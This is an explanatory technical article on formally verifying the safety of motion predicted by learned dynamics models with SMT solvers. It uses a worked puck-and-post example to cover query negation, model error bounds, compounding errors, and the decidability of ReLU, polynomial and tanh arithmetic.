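# Proving the safety of predicted motion with SMT solvers over the real numbers

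## How a question about predicted motion becomes a query: a puck passing a post

A learned dynamics model is a function, usually a neural network, fitted to recordings of motion. It takes the current situation and the action a robot or vehicle is about to take, and predicts the situation a moment later. Planning software for robots, drones and cars uses such models where exact equations are missing or too slow to compute.

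The state is a list of real numbers, such as positions, velocities and angles, that describes the situation at one moment. To predict further ahead, a planner feeds the model's output back into the model. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) writes this as one function applied repeatedly, with a new action each time. The true dynamics is the function that the physical objects actually follow, which physicists can only sometimes write down as equations.

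Suppose a model predicts that a robot will pass a person at a safe distance. No sensor reports the robot's position exactly, so the prediction should ideally hold for every state the robot might be in. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) defines safety to mean that no trajectory from a given starting set may enter a given unsafe set. Even a small starting set contains infinitely many states, so checking them one at a time would never finish.

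An SMT solver can often settle the matter anyway. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. The solver takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and searches for values of the variables that make the formula true. If it finds some, the verdict is "sat" and the solver returns the values. If it establishes that there are none, the verdict is "unsat". (Whether it always reaches a verdict depends on the kind of arithmetic involved, and for functions such as tanh the "sat" verdict comes in a weaker form.)

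Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a function small enough to check by hand:

```
g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3·tanh(1 − x) + 3/2
```

This is already a tiny neural network, with two hidden neurons. The solver returns unsat for the query "x ≥ 0 and g < 0", so g is never negative when x is zero or more. We can confirm this by hand, since g is smallest on that range at x = 0, where it is about 0.18. Without the restriction on x, the query is sat, since g is about −0.39 at x = −1. The unsat result is useful because the solver is sound, meaning that it never returns unsat when a satisfying assignment exists.

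### The query in full

Now for motion. The following example is constructed, with numbers simple enough for a reader to redo every calculation.

A puck slides across a table past a post. Its centre starts with x between 0 and 0.1 m and y between −0.05 and 0.05 m. In the model, the puck moves along x at a constant 1 m/s, so the state needs only the two coordinates (x, y). Each step lasts 0.1 s and turns (x, y) into (x + 0.1, y), and the prediction runs for 20 steps, or two seconds. The model was not fitted to data; it is two lines of arithmetic that stand in for the network.

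The post's centre is at (1.0, 0.5), and the radii of the puck and post add up to 0.3 m. Two discs overlap exactly when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, so we can treat the puck as a point and the post as a disc of radius 0.3 m. The safety condition is then that the centres are at least 0.3 m apart at every step. To avoid a square root, we square both sides and require the squared distance to be at least 0.09 m².

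The query combines the starting box, the motion, and the *opposite* of the safety condition:

```
Start       0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.1   and   −0.05 ≤ y₀ ≤ 0.05

Motion      xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1   and   yₖ₊₁ = yₖ      for k = 0, 1, …, 19

Violation   (x₀ − 1)² + (y₀ − 0.5)² < 0.09
         or (x₁ − 1)² + (y₁ − 0.5)² < 0.09
         or …
         or (x₂₀ − 1)² + (y₂₀ − 0.5)² < 0.09
```

The query has 42 real variables, four bounds, 40 equations and one long "or" with 21 branches. It is unsat because the puck's y never changes and so never exceeds 0.05, which leaves at least 0.45 m between the centres in the y direction. The squared distance is therefore at least 0.2025 and cannot fall below 0.09 in any of the 21 branches.

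A safety claim is about all states, but a solver searches for a single state, so the solver is given the negation of the claim. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the general pattern. The claim is that every input x with property P leads to an output f(x) with property Q. The verifier searches for an x that has P while f(x) lacks Q. It either finds such an x, which is a counterexample, or concludes that none exists and the claim holds.

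They also point out that VNN-LIB, the common query language for neural network verifiers, can express only searches, so whoever writes the query must negate the claim by hand. That is easy to get wrong. The negation of "clear at every step" is "too close at *some* step", so the 21 branches must be joined with "or". If the writer joins them with "and" instead, the formula describes a puck that overlaps the post during the entire two seconds. That query is unsat even if the post stands at (1.0, 0), directly in the puck's path, because the puck is still 0.9 m away at the start. The solver's answer is correct, but it doesn't prove that the puck clears the post.

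With a real learned model, a copy of the network replaces the two motion equations at each step, so twenty steps need twenty copies, and each neuron adds its own equations. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 of the language assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users had to merge all the copies into one larger network before verifying it. The solver then couldn't reuse the bounds from one copy for another, and the file it verified was different from the one that ran on the machine. In version 2.0, a query consists of a version number, a list of declared networks and a list of assertions, and the writer can declare that one network is equal to another.

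### What a thousand simulations leave out

A quicker check would be to run the model from a thousand starting points in the box and see whether any run hits the post. This would give the right answer for this puck, but it might not for a network.

Suppose the network mispredicts only for starts in a patch one millimetre square. The starting box is 100 mm by 100 mm, so the patch covers a ten-thousandth of it. The chance that a thousand random starts all miss the patch is 0.9999 to the power of 1000, or about 90%. Roughly 30,000 starts would reduce that chance to 5%, and no finite number would reduce it to zero. The query, by contrast, covers every pair of real numbers x₀ and y₀ in the box, including those in the patch, so unsat means that no pair satisfies it.

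Simulation is still useful. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), sampling may need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs to prove that failures are absent, but it finds failures quickly, and confidence grows with each further sample that finds none. The survey describes it as often the only feasible option for large complex systems. The journal version, *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, explains that formal verification often has difficulty with large problems because it considers every possible execution. It is sensible to simulate first, since a minute of random runs may refute the claim and make a proof attempt unnecessary.

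The verdict also applies only to what the formula covers, which here is two seconds of motion starting from this one box. Claims without a time limit need a different tool, the barrier certificate, which defines a boundary that the motion cannot cross.

### Boxes, half-planes and several objects

Squared distances work well for round shapes, and straight edges are enough for most others. A half-plane is a single linear inequality. For example, y < 0.2 describes everything below a horizontal line, and 3x + 4y < 5 describes everything on one side of a sloping line. A box is four half-planes joined by "and", and any other convex polygon is a similar list of inequalities. A point is inside the shape if it satisfies every inequality on the list and outside if it violates at least one.

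One could replace the round post with the square that encloses it, 0.7 < x < 1.3 and 0.2 < y < 0.8. Every constraint in the puck query is then linear, and solvers handle linear arithmetic best. The square covers the whole post, so a proof that the puck misses the square also proves that it misses the post. The square's corners lie outside the post, so a counterexample there may be a false alarm.

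A second moving object adds its own variables and motion equations. Two pucks A and B violate the safety condition at step k if the squared distance between A's (xₖ, yₖ) and B's (xₖ, yₖ) is less than the square of the sum of their radii. Every pair of objects needs a branch for this violation at every step. Five moving objects form ten pairs, which require 210 branches over 21 moments, not counting those for posts.

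*AUTONAV* (Sarwar, Samanta and Ray, 2025) describes a working system that uses these pieces for the reverse purpose. It plans a robot's route through a mapped room with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Here sat is the desired result, because the satisfying values give the route. Each way-point is a pair of real variables. Each obstacle is a rectangle, enlarged on every side by more than the robot's radius so that the robot can be treated as a point. To keep the stretch between two way-points clear of a rectangle, the formula requires values a, b and c such that both way-points lie on one side of the line ax + by + c = 0 and all four corners of the rectangle lie on the other. Because the solver has to find the line as well as the way-points, products such as ax make the formula nonlinear.

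The write-up seems to confuse "and" with "or" in the way described above. The constraint that keeps single way-points off the obstacles requires x *and* y both to differ from those of each obstacle point. Taken literally, that bars the robot from every row and column that an obstacle touches. Using "or" instead would match the surrounding text.

Z3 took about one second on formulas with 2,344 constraints, but between 9 and 37 seconds on formulas with 2,578, about 10% more. Standard graph search took two seconds in the first test environment and 27 to 30 in the second, so Z3 was usually faster. Seven runs are too few to establish a general rule, but solvers are typically this sensitive to modest changes in a formula, which is a reason for caution when extrapolating from success on a small problem.

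### Making room for model error

So far the query treats the model as exact. No learned model is. Suppose someone has established that, wherever the puck may be, the model's prediction for one step is off by at most ε in each coordinate. This number is the model error bound. Establishing it is a separate job, done from known equations in fortunate cases and otherwise from data plus assumptions. Once one has it, it enters the query as new variables:

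```
xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1 + aₖ     −ε ≤ aₖ ≤ ε
yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + bₖ           −ε ≤ bₖ ≤ ε       for k = 0, 1, …, 19
```

The 40 new variables can take any values within their bounds, so the search covers every sequence of errors. The errors need not be random or cancel out, so the search also covers a model that is always wrong in the same direction.

With ε = 0.01 m the query stays unsat. In the worst case, the puck drifts towards the post as fast as the bound permits while lagging behind in x. After k steps, its y can be as high as 0.05 + 0.01k and its x as low as 0.09k. It comes closest at step 12, when it is at (1.08, 0.17), 0.340 m from the post's centre. The square version of the post also gives unsat, so linear arithmetic would have been enough here.

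With ε = 0.02 m the query becomes sat, and the earliest violation comes at step 8. One counterexample starts at (0.1, 0.05) and has an error of 0.0125 m in x and 0.02 m in y at every step. After eight steps the puck is at (1.0, 0.21), only 0.29 m from the post's centre. By step 10 the distance can fall to 0.25 m. The proof fails at an ε of about 0.0128 m, so the model's measured error in each coordinate must be below that at every step for the proof to apply.

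A cruder way to allow for error is to leave the motion equations alone and enlarge the obstacle. This needs no extra variables, but the size of the margin depends on how errors add up over the steps and needs a separate formula. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a method for planning with learned models, builds the model's error into its formulation and mentions tightening the constraints by a safety margin as an alternative.

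### Between the samples

The query checks 21 instants. What the puck does in the tenth of a second between two of them appears nowhere in it.

That hardly matters for a slow puck, but suppose the puck moves at 10 m/s and the post is at (1.5, 0). The puck's x is now between 1.0 and 1.1 at step 1 and between 2.0 and 2.1 at step 2. It is never closer than 0.4 m to the post at any sample, so the query is unsat even though the puck goes through the post. Working systems have this gap too. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), which steers a robot among hidden moving obstacles, has guarantees that hold in continuous time, but the version that runs enforces its constraints only at sampled moments and, as the paper acknowledges, does not rule out violations in between.

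*Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning* (Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira, 2025) describes the old remedy as a combination of smaller steps, which make the problem bigger, and larger obstacles, which may rule out good motions. The puck covers 0.1 m per step, so it is always within 0.05 m of its position at the nearest sample. If no sample comes within 0.35 m of the post's centre, the puck doesn't come within 0.3 m between samples. But when the radius sum is raised to 0.35 m, the query with ε = 0.01 m becomes sat at step 11, where the puck can be 0.34 m away. Even 0.35 m is slightly too small, because with errors included the longest possible step is 0.1105 m, half of which is a little over 0.055 m. A radius sum of 0.3553 m would be safe, but the query is then sat already at step 10.

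This counterexample is an artefact of the enlargement. One can remove it by describing the path itself. If the puck moves in a straight line between samples, every point on the way has the form

```
x = xₖ + λ·(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)
y = yₖ + λ·(yₖ₊₁ − yₖ)       0 ≤ λ ≤ 1
```

and the violation becomes that, for some k, this point lies within 0.3 m of the post's centre. A single λ serves all 20 stretches, because the solver needs only one bad point on one of them. The query is unsat again. The closest the puck can come is 0.337 m, about halfway between steps 11 and 12. With two moving objects, both positions must use the same λ: their paths may cross without the objects ever meeting.

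Geometry also allows a smaller enlargement. If both ends of a straight stretch 0.1105 m long are at least R from a point, then by Pythagoras no part of the stretch is closer to the point than the square root of R² − 0.0553². An R of about 0.3051 m makes that distance 0.3 m. The margin shrinks from five and a half centimetres to five millimetres, and the query is unsat without any λ. The wide margin also holds for curved paths, as long as the puck's speed stays within its limit, whereas the narrow margin and the λ encoding both require a straight path.

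Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira face a harder version of the problem because they plan motion rather than only check it. A verifier searches for one λ at which the motion is unsafe, but a planner must ensure that the motion is safe at every λ, and their optimiser, like most, cannot handle "every" directly. The standard solution is to require that both ends of a stretch lie beyond the same edge of the obstacle, so that everything between them does too. The puck passes even this test with ε = 0.01 m and the square post, because it stays at or below y = 0.2 up to step 15 and is beyond x = 1.3 from step 15 onwards. This proves that the motion between samples is safe using only linear arithmetic. However, the rule forbids a vehicle from cutting past a corner from one side to the next in a single step. Their own constraint permits this if some point of the stretch, which the optimiser is free to choose,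 lies beyond both edges.

For pairs of moving robots, *Multi-agent Motion Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses a test without λ. The test takes the distance between the midpoints of the two stretches and subtracts half the length of each stretch. If the result is at least the robots' combined size plus an allowance for error, the triangle inequality guarantees that the robots cannot touch while the two stretches overlap in time. The paper measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences in x and y, which keeps the arithmetic close to linear.

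Summing radii is exact for discs, but a disc around a long vehicle includes a lot of empty space. Tracking the vehicle's corners avoids this but can miss collisions, as Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) show in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*. When a rectangle moves along a path without turning, two opposite corners trace the edges of the area it sweeps, and the slope of the path determines which two. If a rectangular aircraft descends and then climbs, the pair changes at the lowest point, where the flat underside of the aircraft extends beyond all the corner traces. The corner test would miss an obstacle in that gap, and the aircraft would hit it. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin therefore also check the whole rectangle at every point where the pair changes, and they prove that the combined test neither misses a collision nor raises a false alarm.

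### How errors grow when predictions feed on each other

In the puck query, the errors added up, so ten steps gave a total error of ten times ε. In most motion, though, a small displacement now can cause a larger one later. The Lipschitz constant L measures this effect as the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the puck, L is 1, because two pucks side by side stay the same distance apart.

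Write m for the learned model and f for the true dynamics, pₖ for the predicted state after k steps and sₖ for the true one, and eₖ for the distance between them. The derivation in *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) inserts one intermediate term, the model's prediction from the *true* state:

```
eₖ₊₁ = ‖m(pₖ) − f(sₖ)‖
     ≤ ‖m(pₖ) − m(sₖ)‖ + ‖m(sₖ) − f(sₖ)‖
     ≤ L·eₖ + ε
```

Here the first part is the old error, stretched by at most L, and the second is the fresh error of this step, at most ε. If both start from the same state, e₀ is 0, so e₁ is at most ε, e₂ at most Lε + ε, and e₃ at most L²ε + Lε + ε. After K steps the sum is ε(1 + L + … + L^(K−1)), and the usual trick for geometric series (multiply by L, subtract) gives

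```
e_K ≤ ε · (L^K − 1) / (L − 1)          for L ≠ 1
e_K ≤ K · ε                            for L = 1
```

With ε = 0.01 m and L = 1.1, a stretch of ten per cent per step, the bound is about 0.16 m after 10 steps and 0.57 m after 20 steps (two seconds). With L = 1, it would be 0.10 m and 0.20 m. With L = 0.9, it approaches 0.10 m but never reaches it, however long the prediction runs.

The inequality has been widely known for some time. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved a version for models that predict probabilities. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term L^K·e₀ to account for a small error in the starting state. The puck query does not need that term, since the starting box already contains every possible starting state.

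*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) arrives at the same bound using the Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics instead of the model's, so the intermediate term is the true motion from the *predicted* state. Bounding this constant requires knowledge of the physics, whereas a network's constant can, at least in principle, be bounded from its weights. The advantage for a proof is that ε has to hold only at the states the model predicts, which one can list in advance, rather than at the states the real object visits.

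e_K is the margin for the crude method of enlarging the obstacle step by step. An error of 0.01 m in each coordinate can be 0.0141 m in length, so by step 11 the puck needs a margin of 0.156 m on top of the 0.3 m, making 0.456 m. The model's own path is then at least 0.461 m from the post's centre, so with the exact value of L the proof succeeds with half a centimetre to spare, compared with four centimetres using error variables. An analyst who could show only that L is at most 1.1 would have to add 0.19 m by step 9, making 0.49 m. The predicted path passes 0.45 m from the centre at that step, so the proof would fail even though the puck's motion is the same. Error variables avoid this loss because the solver works through the model's actual equations instead of assuming the worst stretching everywhere, but solving takes longer.

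*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) tries to avoid compounding errors by training a model to predict the state K steps ahead in a single application. The total error is then the error of that one prediction, with no powers of L. But the paper acknowledges that the far future is harder to learn, so this error may itself grow with K. When L is below 1, the step-by-step bound is mild anyway, and experiments are needed to determine whether predicting in one step is better. The verifier's query would be much smaller, with one copy of the network instead of K, but it could not check the states in between unless the model predicted them as well.

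### Three claims that are easy to run together

An unsat result on the original puck query establishes that the model is safe. This is a fact about a formula, and it doesn't depend on whether a real puck exists.

*The model is close to the true dynamics.* Whether this is true depends on the friction and tilt of the real table, and no query so far has tested it. The number ε represents how close the model is, and it has to come from outside the queries.

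*The true system is safe.* This is the goal, but it does not follow from the other two claims alone. Suppose the model is provably safe and the real puck's motion differs from the prediction by at most 0.02 m per step. The real puck can still hit the post at step 8. To rule this out, the proof must account for the error. If the query is unsat for *every* sequence of errors up to ε, and the real errors never exceed ε, then the real motion is one of those the solver has proved collision-free.

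The bound must hold everywhere those motions can go. With ε = 0.01 m, they stay within x from 0 to 2.3 m and y from −0.25 to 0.25 m, a much larger area than the starting box, so an ε measured only near the start would not support the conclusion. *SAD-Flower* acknowledges that without access to the true dynamics, nothing can formally guarantee that a plan matches how the real system moves. It presents building the error bound into the constraints as a principled way to keep the plan safe anyway.

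The model in the formula may differ from the model on the robot. Solvers usually calculate with real numbers and computers with rounded ones, a mismatch that both Cordeiro and colleagues and Roy and colleagues count among the field's open problems. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) had a similar problem. It used MATLAB for simulations and dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, for proofs, and the two programs may interpret the exponential function slightly differently. This did no harm in the simulations, which only suggested candidates for dReal to check. For the deployed system, the paper assumed that the dynamics, including the network's weights and functions, are the same as in the dReal queries.

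## Three kinds of learned model, and what a solver can decide

So far the puck has moved in a straight line, and its motion equations have contained only sums. A model fitted to recordings of a real table would be more complicated, because few tables are perfectly level. Suppose the recordings show the puck drifting sideways towards the post, and three engineers each fit a different function to the drift. They all keep xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1 and replace the equation for y:

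```
ReLU network    yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + 0.05·max(0, xₖ − 0.45)
Polynomial      yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + 0.02·xₖ²
Tanh network    yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + 0.02·tanh(xₖ)
```

These one-line functions stand in for models with hundreds of neurons or terms. Working through the steps by hand shows that the puck's centre stays at least 0.36 m from the post's centre under all three, so none of the queries has a satisfying assignment. But the queries require different kinds of arithmetic, and for the kind that includes tanh, no known procedure is guaranteed to finish with an exact answer.

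### ReLU networks: straight pieces and many cases

ReLU is the function max(0, b), which many networks apply at each neuron. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a solver can treat a neuron with input b and output f as a choice between two sets of linear constraints:

```
(b > 0 and f = b)   or   (b ≤ 0 and f = 0)
```

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the neuron by two-way conditions, in which f = b exactly when b > 0, and f = 0 exactly when b ≤ 0. These conditions contradict each other when b = 0, because the second makes f zero and therefore equal to b, which the first allows only when b is positive. As written, the formula excludes every state in which some neuron's input is zero, so a solver would miss a counterexample there. One-way conditions ("if b > 0, then f = b") fix the formula, and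 the paper's theorems still hold with this correction.

With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The puck's model has one neuron per step, so 20 steps give 1,048,576 combinations. A solver can rule out nearly all of them by tracking bounds. At step k, x lies between 0.1k and 0.1k + 0.1, so the neuron's input xₖ − 0.45 is negative up to step 3 and positive from step 5 on. Only the sign at step 4 is undecided, which leaves two cases. Larger networks and larger starting boxes leave more signs undecided, and every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete.

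Within each case the motion is linear, but the squared distance is a quadratic polynomial. Replacing the post with its enclosing square would remove the polynomial, but here it produces a false alarm. A puck that starts at (0.09, 0.05) is at (1.29, 0.206) after 12 steps, which is just inside the square's corner but 0.41 m from the post's centre. Also requiring |x − 1| + |y − 0.5| < 0.425 adds four half-planes that cut off the corners. The resulting octagon still covers the whole post, and the query is again unsat, now using only linear arithmetic.

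### Polynomial models: cutting the plane into cells

Polynomial arithmetic over the reals is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm can determine whether any given formula is true. Alfred Tarski proved this around 1950. The same problem over the whole numbers is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. The reals are easier because a polynomial in one variable can change sign only at its roots, and it has finitely many of them.

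Tarski's algorithm was far too slow to use. In 1975 George Collins introduced cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides space into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. Checking one sample point per cell then determines whether the formula holds at every point in that cell.

The original puck never rises above y = 0.05, so a small example is whether any point at or below that line can lie inside the post:

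```
y ≤ 0.05   and   (x − 1)² + (y − 0.5)² − 0.09 < 0
```

CAD first eliminates y by finding the values of x at which the arrangement of the curves changes. The post's polynomial, written as a quadratic in y, is y² − y + (x − 1)² + 0.16. Its discriminant, 0.36 − 4(x − 1)², is zero at x = 0.7 and x = 1.3, where the upper and lower edges of the disc meet. The arrangement would also change wherever the circle crossed the line y = 0.05. CAD checks for crossings by computing a resultant, a polynomial in x that is zero wherever the two curves meet. Here, substituting 0.05 for y gives the resultant (x − 1)² + 0.1125, which is never zero, so the circle and the line don't cross.

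The two critical values divide the x-axis into three intervals and two single points. Above each of these, the line and the circle cut the vertical strip into cells. There are 3 cells to the left of the post, 5 at x = 0.7, 7 across the post, 5 at x = 1.3 and 3 to the right, for a total of 23. The post's polynomial is negative in only one cell, the interior of the disc. That cell's sample point, (1, 0.5), is above the line, so the formula is unsat.

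Fifteen of the 23 cells are curves or points with no area. If every condition is a strict inequality, a solver can skip these cells, because any solution is surrounded by other solutions nearby. *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five variables in which a full decomposition has about 2,000 cells and the reduced one has fewer than 100. Motion equations are not strict inequalities, so the shortcut applies to a query like the puck's only after someone has substituted them away.

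Most of the computation goes into eliminating variables. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resultant of two polynomials of degree d in every variable has a worst-case degree of 2d² in each remaining variable. Starting from quadratics, the degree can reach 8, then 128, then 32,768 and, after four eliminations, more than two billion. This growth is doubly exponential in the number of variables, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially as variables are added.

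The polynomial puck avoids most of this difficulty because substitution expresses every position in terms of x₀ and y₀, which leaves two variables and polynomials of degree four. A model whose polynomial takes its own output as input is much harder for the solver. Suppose air drag reduces the puck's speed v by 0.01·v² at every step. After 20 steps, the speed is a polynomial of degree 2²⁰, about a million, in the initial speed. The solver can instead keep each intermediate speed as a separate variable so no equation exceeds degree two, but then it has 20 more variables to eliminate.

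### How NLSAT avoids most of the cells

Z3 uses a procedure called NLSAT, which chooses values for the variables one at a time and backtracks when no value for the next variable satisfies the constraints. It builds cells only where this happens. In the example above, it might begin with x = 2. The post's condition then becomes (y − 0.5)² < −0.91, which no y satisfies.

Trying x = 2.1 next would fail in the same way, so NLSAT generalises the failure. It computes only the CAD cell around x = 2, finds that the failure extends to every x above 1.3, and adds a lemma to the formula, which is a new condition that any point inside the post must have x ≤ 1.3. If it then tries x = 1, a point inside the post must have y between 0.2 and 0.8, which contradicts y ≤ 0.05. The cell for this conflict covers every x between 0.7 and 1.3. Three more conflicts rule out x < 0.7 and the boundary points x = 0.7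 and x = 1.3. NLSAT therefore works through five conflicts instead of 23 cells. In formulas with many "or" branches, a lemma from one branch can also save work in others.

Each lemma still requires some discriminants and resultants, which are slow to compute when the polynomials have high degree. Promies and colleagues reduce this work by deliberately making cells smaller. Where a high-degree curve would form the edge of a cell, they insert a straight boundary x = c between the curve and the sample point. Computing a resultant with a straight boundary only takes a substitution. Smaller cells exclude less of the search space, so the solver needs more of them, and the first version of the method could run forever. They then changed the method to guarantee termination and found that the savings can outweigh the extra cells if the solver chooses well when to insert a boundary.

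A related method, cylindrical algebraic coverings, also generalises from failed sample points but keeps this reasoning separate from the part of the solver that handles "and" and "or". In the experiments in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020), a solver based on NLSAT performed best overall, but a limited implementation of coverings beat it on a substantial number of problems.

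### Recent results on polynomial formulas

Ding and colleagues compared four established solvers with their own, HELMS, giving each 60 seconds per formula. HELMS starts by jumping from cell to cell in search of a solution and turns to complete methods only if that fails. The numbers of formulas solved were:

| Formulas | Total | Z3 | Yices2 | cvc5 | MathSAT5 | HELMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
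| Standard library, strict inequalities | 2,139 | 2,128 | 2,120 | 2,095 | 1,770 | 2,125 |
| Random, degree 20 to 30 | 100 | 17 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chosen for difficult mathematical properties | 21 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |

The top row overstates how close the problem is to being solved, because 2,030 of its 2,139 formulas come from a single family, meti-tarski. The random formulas all have solutions, so HELMS's perfect score on them shows that it is good at finding counterexamples, but a safety proof needs an unsat verdict. Fourteen of the 21 difficult formulas are unsat. HELMS proved 10 of these, and no established solver proved more than 4.

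An older comparison, *DNLSAT* (Wang, 2024), covers the whole library, including equations. It ran 12,134 formulas with a limit of 20 minutes each. Z3 solved 90%, Yices2 91% and cvc5 93%. Without the meti-tarski family, these rates fall to 77%, 79% and 85%. The best solver varies from family to family. Of 821 formulas from the LassoRanker family, cvc5 solved 775 and Z3 318. Of 45 formulas about packing spheres, Z3 solved 33 and cvc5 17. A polynomial query that one solver fails to decide is therefore worth trying on others.

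### Sine, exp and an open question

Models of vehicles usually contain sines and cosines, because a vehicle with heading θ moves in proportion to cos θ in one direction and sin θ in the other. Adding an unrestricted sine to polynomial arithmetic over the reals makes the theory undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so a formula over the reals can express any polynomial equation over the whole numbers, and no algorithm can determine for every such equation whether it has a solution. This argument depends on sine having infinitely many zeros, so it does not apply to a heading limited to one full turn, although that limit alone does not provide an algorithm either.

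The exponential function never repeats, so it can't be used in the same way to pick out the whole numbers. Tarski asked whether polynomial arithmetic with exp is decidable, and the question has been open since the 1950s. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in the 1990s that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials and algebraic equations, is true.

Exp is relevant to neural networks because it defines two of their common activation functions. The sigmoid is exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), and tanh is (exp(x) − exp(−x))/(exp(x) + exp(−x)). Isac and colleagues prove that verifying a certain class of networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's arithmetic with exp is. These networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, which is ln(max(0, x) + 1).

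One direction of the proof replaces each y = sigmoid(x) in the formula with (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x). Tanh and NLReLU have similar translations, so an algorithm for arithmetic with exp would verify all these networks.

For the converse, Isac and colleagues have to recover multiplication and an exponential from networks, which only add, scale by constants and apply activation functions. They start by building the logarithm. For x of at least 1, ln(x) is NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they combine inverse functions:

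```
sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
   = [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x)
   = ln x
```

A formula can express the inverse of the sigmoid without computing it, by introducing a variable a and requiring sigmoid(a) = x. Logarithms then define multiplication for positive numbers, since c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. Products and logarithms can be used to define exp(1/(1 + x²)), and by another result of Macintyre and Wilkie, an algorithm for arithmetic with this function would answer Tarski's question.

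The converse depends on NLReLU, which appears in both cases of the logarithm. For networks that use only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, the paper proves only that verification is decidable if arithmetic with exp is. Verification of ordinary tanh networks might therefore still be decidable even if that arithmetic is not. Isac and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to remove NLReLU from the proof. They also cite an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. That result is of limited use for predicting motion, because a network that takes its own predictions as input in effect gains layers with every step.

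### Solving up to delta

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) avoids these obstacles by changing what the solver has to decide. The user chooses a small positive number δ and gives every variable a finite range. The procedure rewrites each condition as an equation f = 0, adding a variable if the condition is an inequality. It then returns one of two verdicts. "Unsat" means the original formula has no solution. "Delta-sat" means the formula has a solution after every f = 0 is loosened to |f| ≤ δ. If both statements are true, the procedure may return either verdict.

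With this change the problem becomes decidable for polynomials, exp, sine, tanh and the solutions of many differential equations. The proof uses a grid over the box formed by the finite ranges, fine enough that no f changes by more than δ/4 between any point of the box and the nearest grid point. The procedure computes each f at every grid point to within δ/8 and tests whether the computed size is below δ/2. If a grid point passes the test for the whole formula, the true values there are below 5δ/8, so the loosened formula has a solution. If no grid point passes, then at every grid point some equation that the formula needs is off by at least 3δ/8. At any other point in the box, the equation that fails at the nearest grid point is still off by at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8, so the original formula has no solution.

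The argument needs both a bounded range and a positive δ. An unbounded range would require infinitely many grid points, and with δ = 0 the procedure would have to determine whether a computed number is exactly zero, which it cannot do by approximation.

The grid is useless in practice because it would have 10¹²⁶ points with 1,000 values for each of the puck query's 42 variables. The solver dReal, which grew out of this theory, works with whole boxes instead. One part chooses which branches of each "or" to pursue, and another searches for a solution to the resulting conditions by repeating two operations.

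*Pruning* removes parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, then y² is between 4 and 16, and x − y² is between −15 and −2. That interval excludes zero, so the solver can discard the upper half of y's range without checking individual points.

*Branching* cuts a box in two when pruning makes no more progress. The solver puts both halves on a list and continues with one of them. Smaller boxes give tighter ranges, so pruning may work again. If pruning removes every box, the solver returns unsat. If a box survives until all its sides are shorter than a preset length, the solver returns delta-sat.

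For the tanh puck, pruning alone is enough. At step 10, x is between 1.0 and 1.1. Since tanh is increasing, adding up its largest possible values over the first ten steps shows that y is at most 0.1443. The squared distance is then at least (0.5 − 0.1443)², about 0.126, which is above the limit of 0.09. The same calculation eliminates the other 20 branches. Pruning works here despite the lack of a general algorithm for tanh because the puck passes well clear of the post.

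The unsat verdict is exact because pruning never discards a solution. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that dReal can produce a logical proof of its answer for a separate program to check. Delta-sat is weaker because the solver may return it even when the motion is safe. Suppose a puck's smallest squared distance from the post's centre is 0.0901, the limit is 0.09, and the query expresses the distance directly in terms of the starting position. The puck is safe because it stays above the limit. With δ = 0.001, the loosened limit is 0.091, which is above 0.0901, so the solver may return delta-sat. With δ = 0.00005, the loosened limit is 0.09005, which is below 0.0901, so the solver has to return unsat.

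Gao and colleagues argue that delta-sat is informative even when the original formula is unsat, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. The example supports them, since this puck clears the limit by less than 0.2 mm. In the full puck query, δ also loosens the motion equations, so each coordinate may depart from the model by up to δ at every step, just as it could with error variables and ε = δ. A δ of 0.001 lets the puck stray by a centimetre over ten steps, and few models are accurate enough to rule out an error of that size. But unsat does not guarantee a margin of δ, because the solver may also return unsat for a puck with almost no margin, so anyone who needs a margin has to write it into the query.

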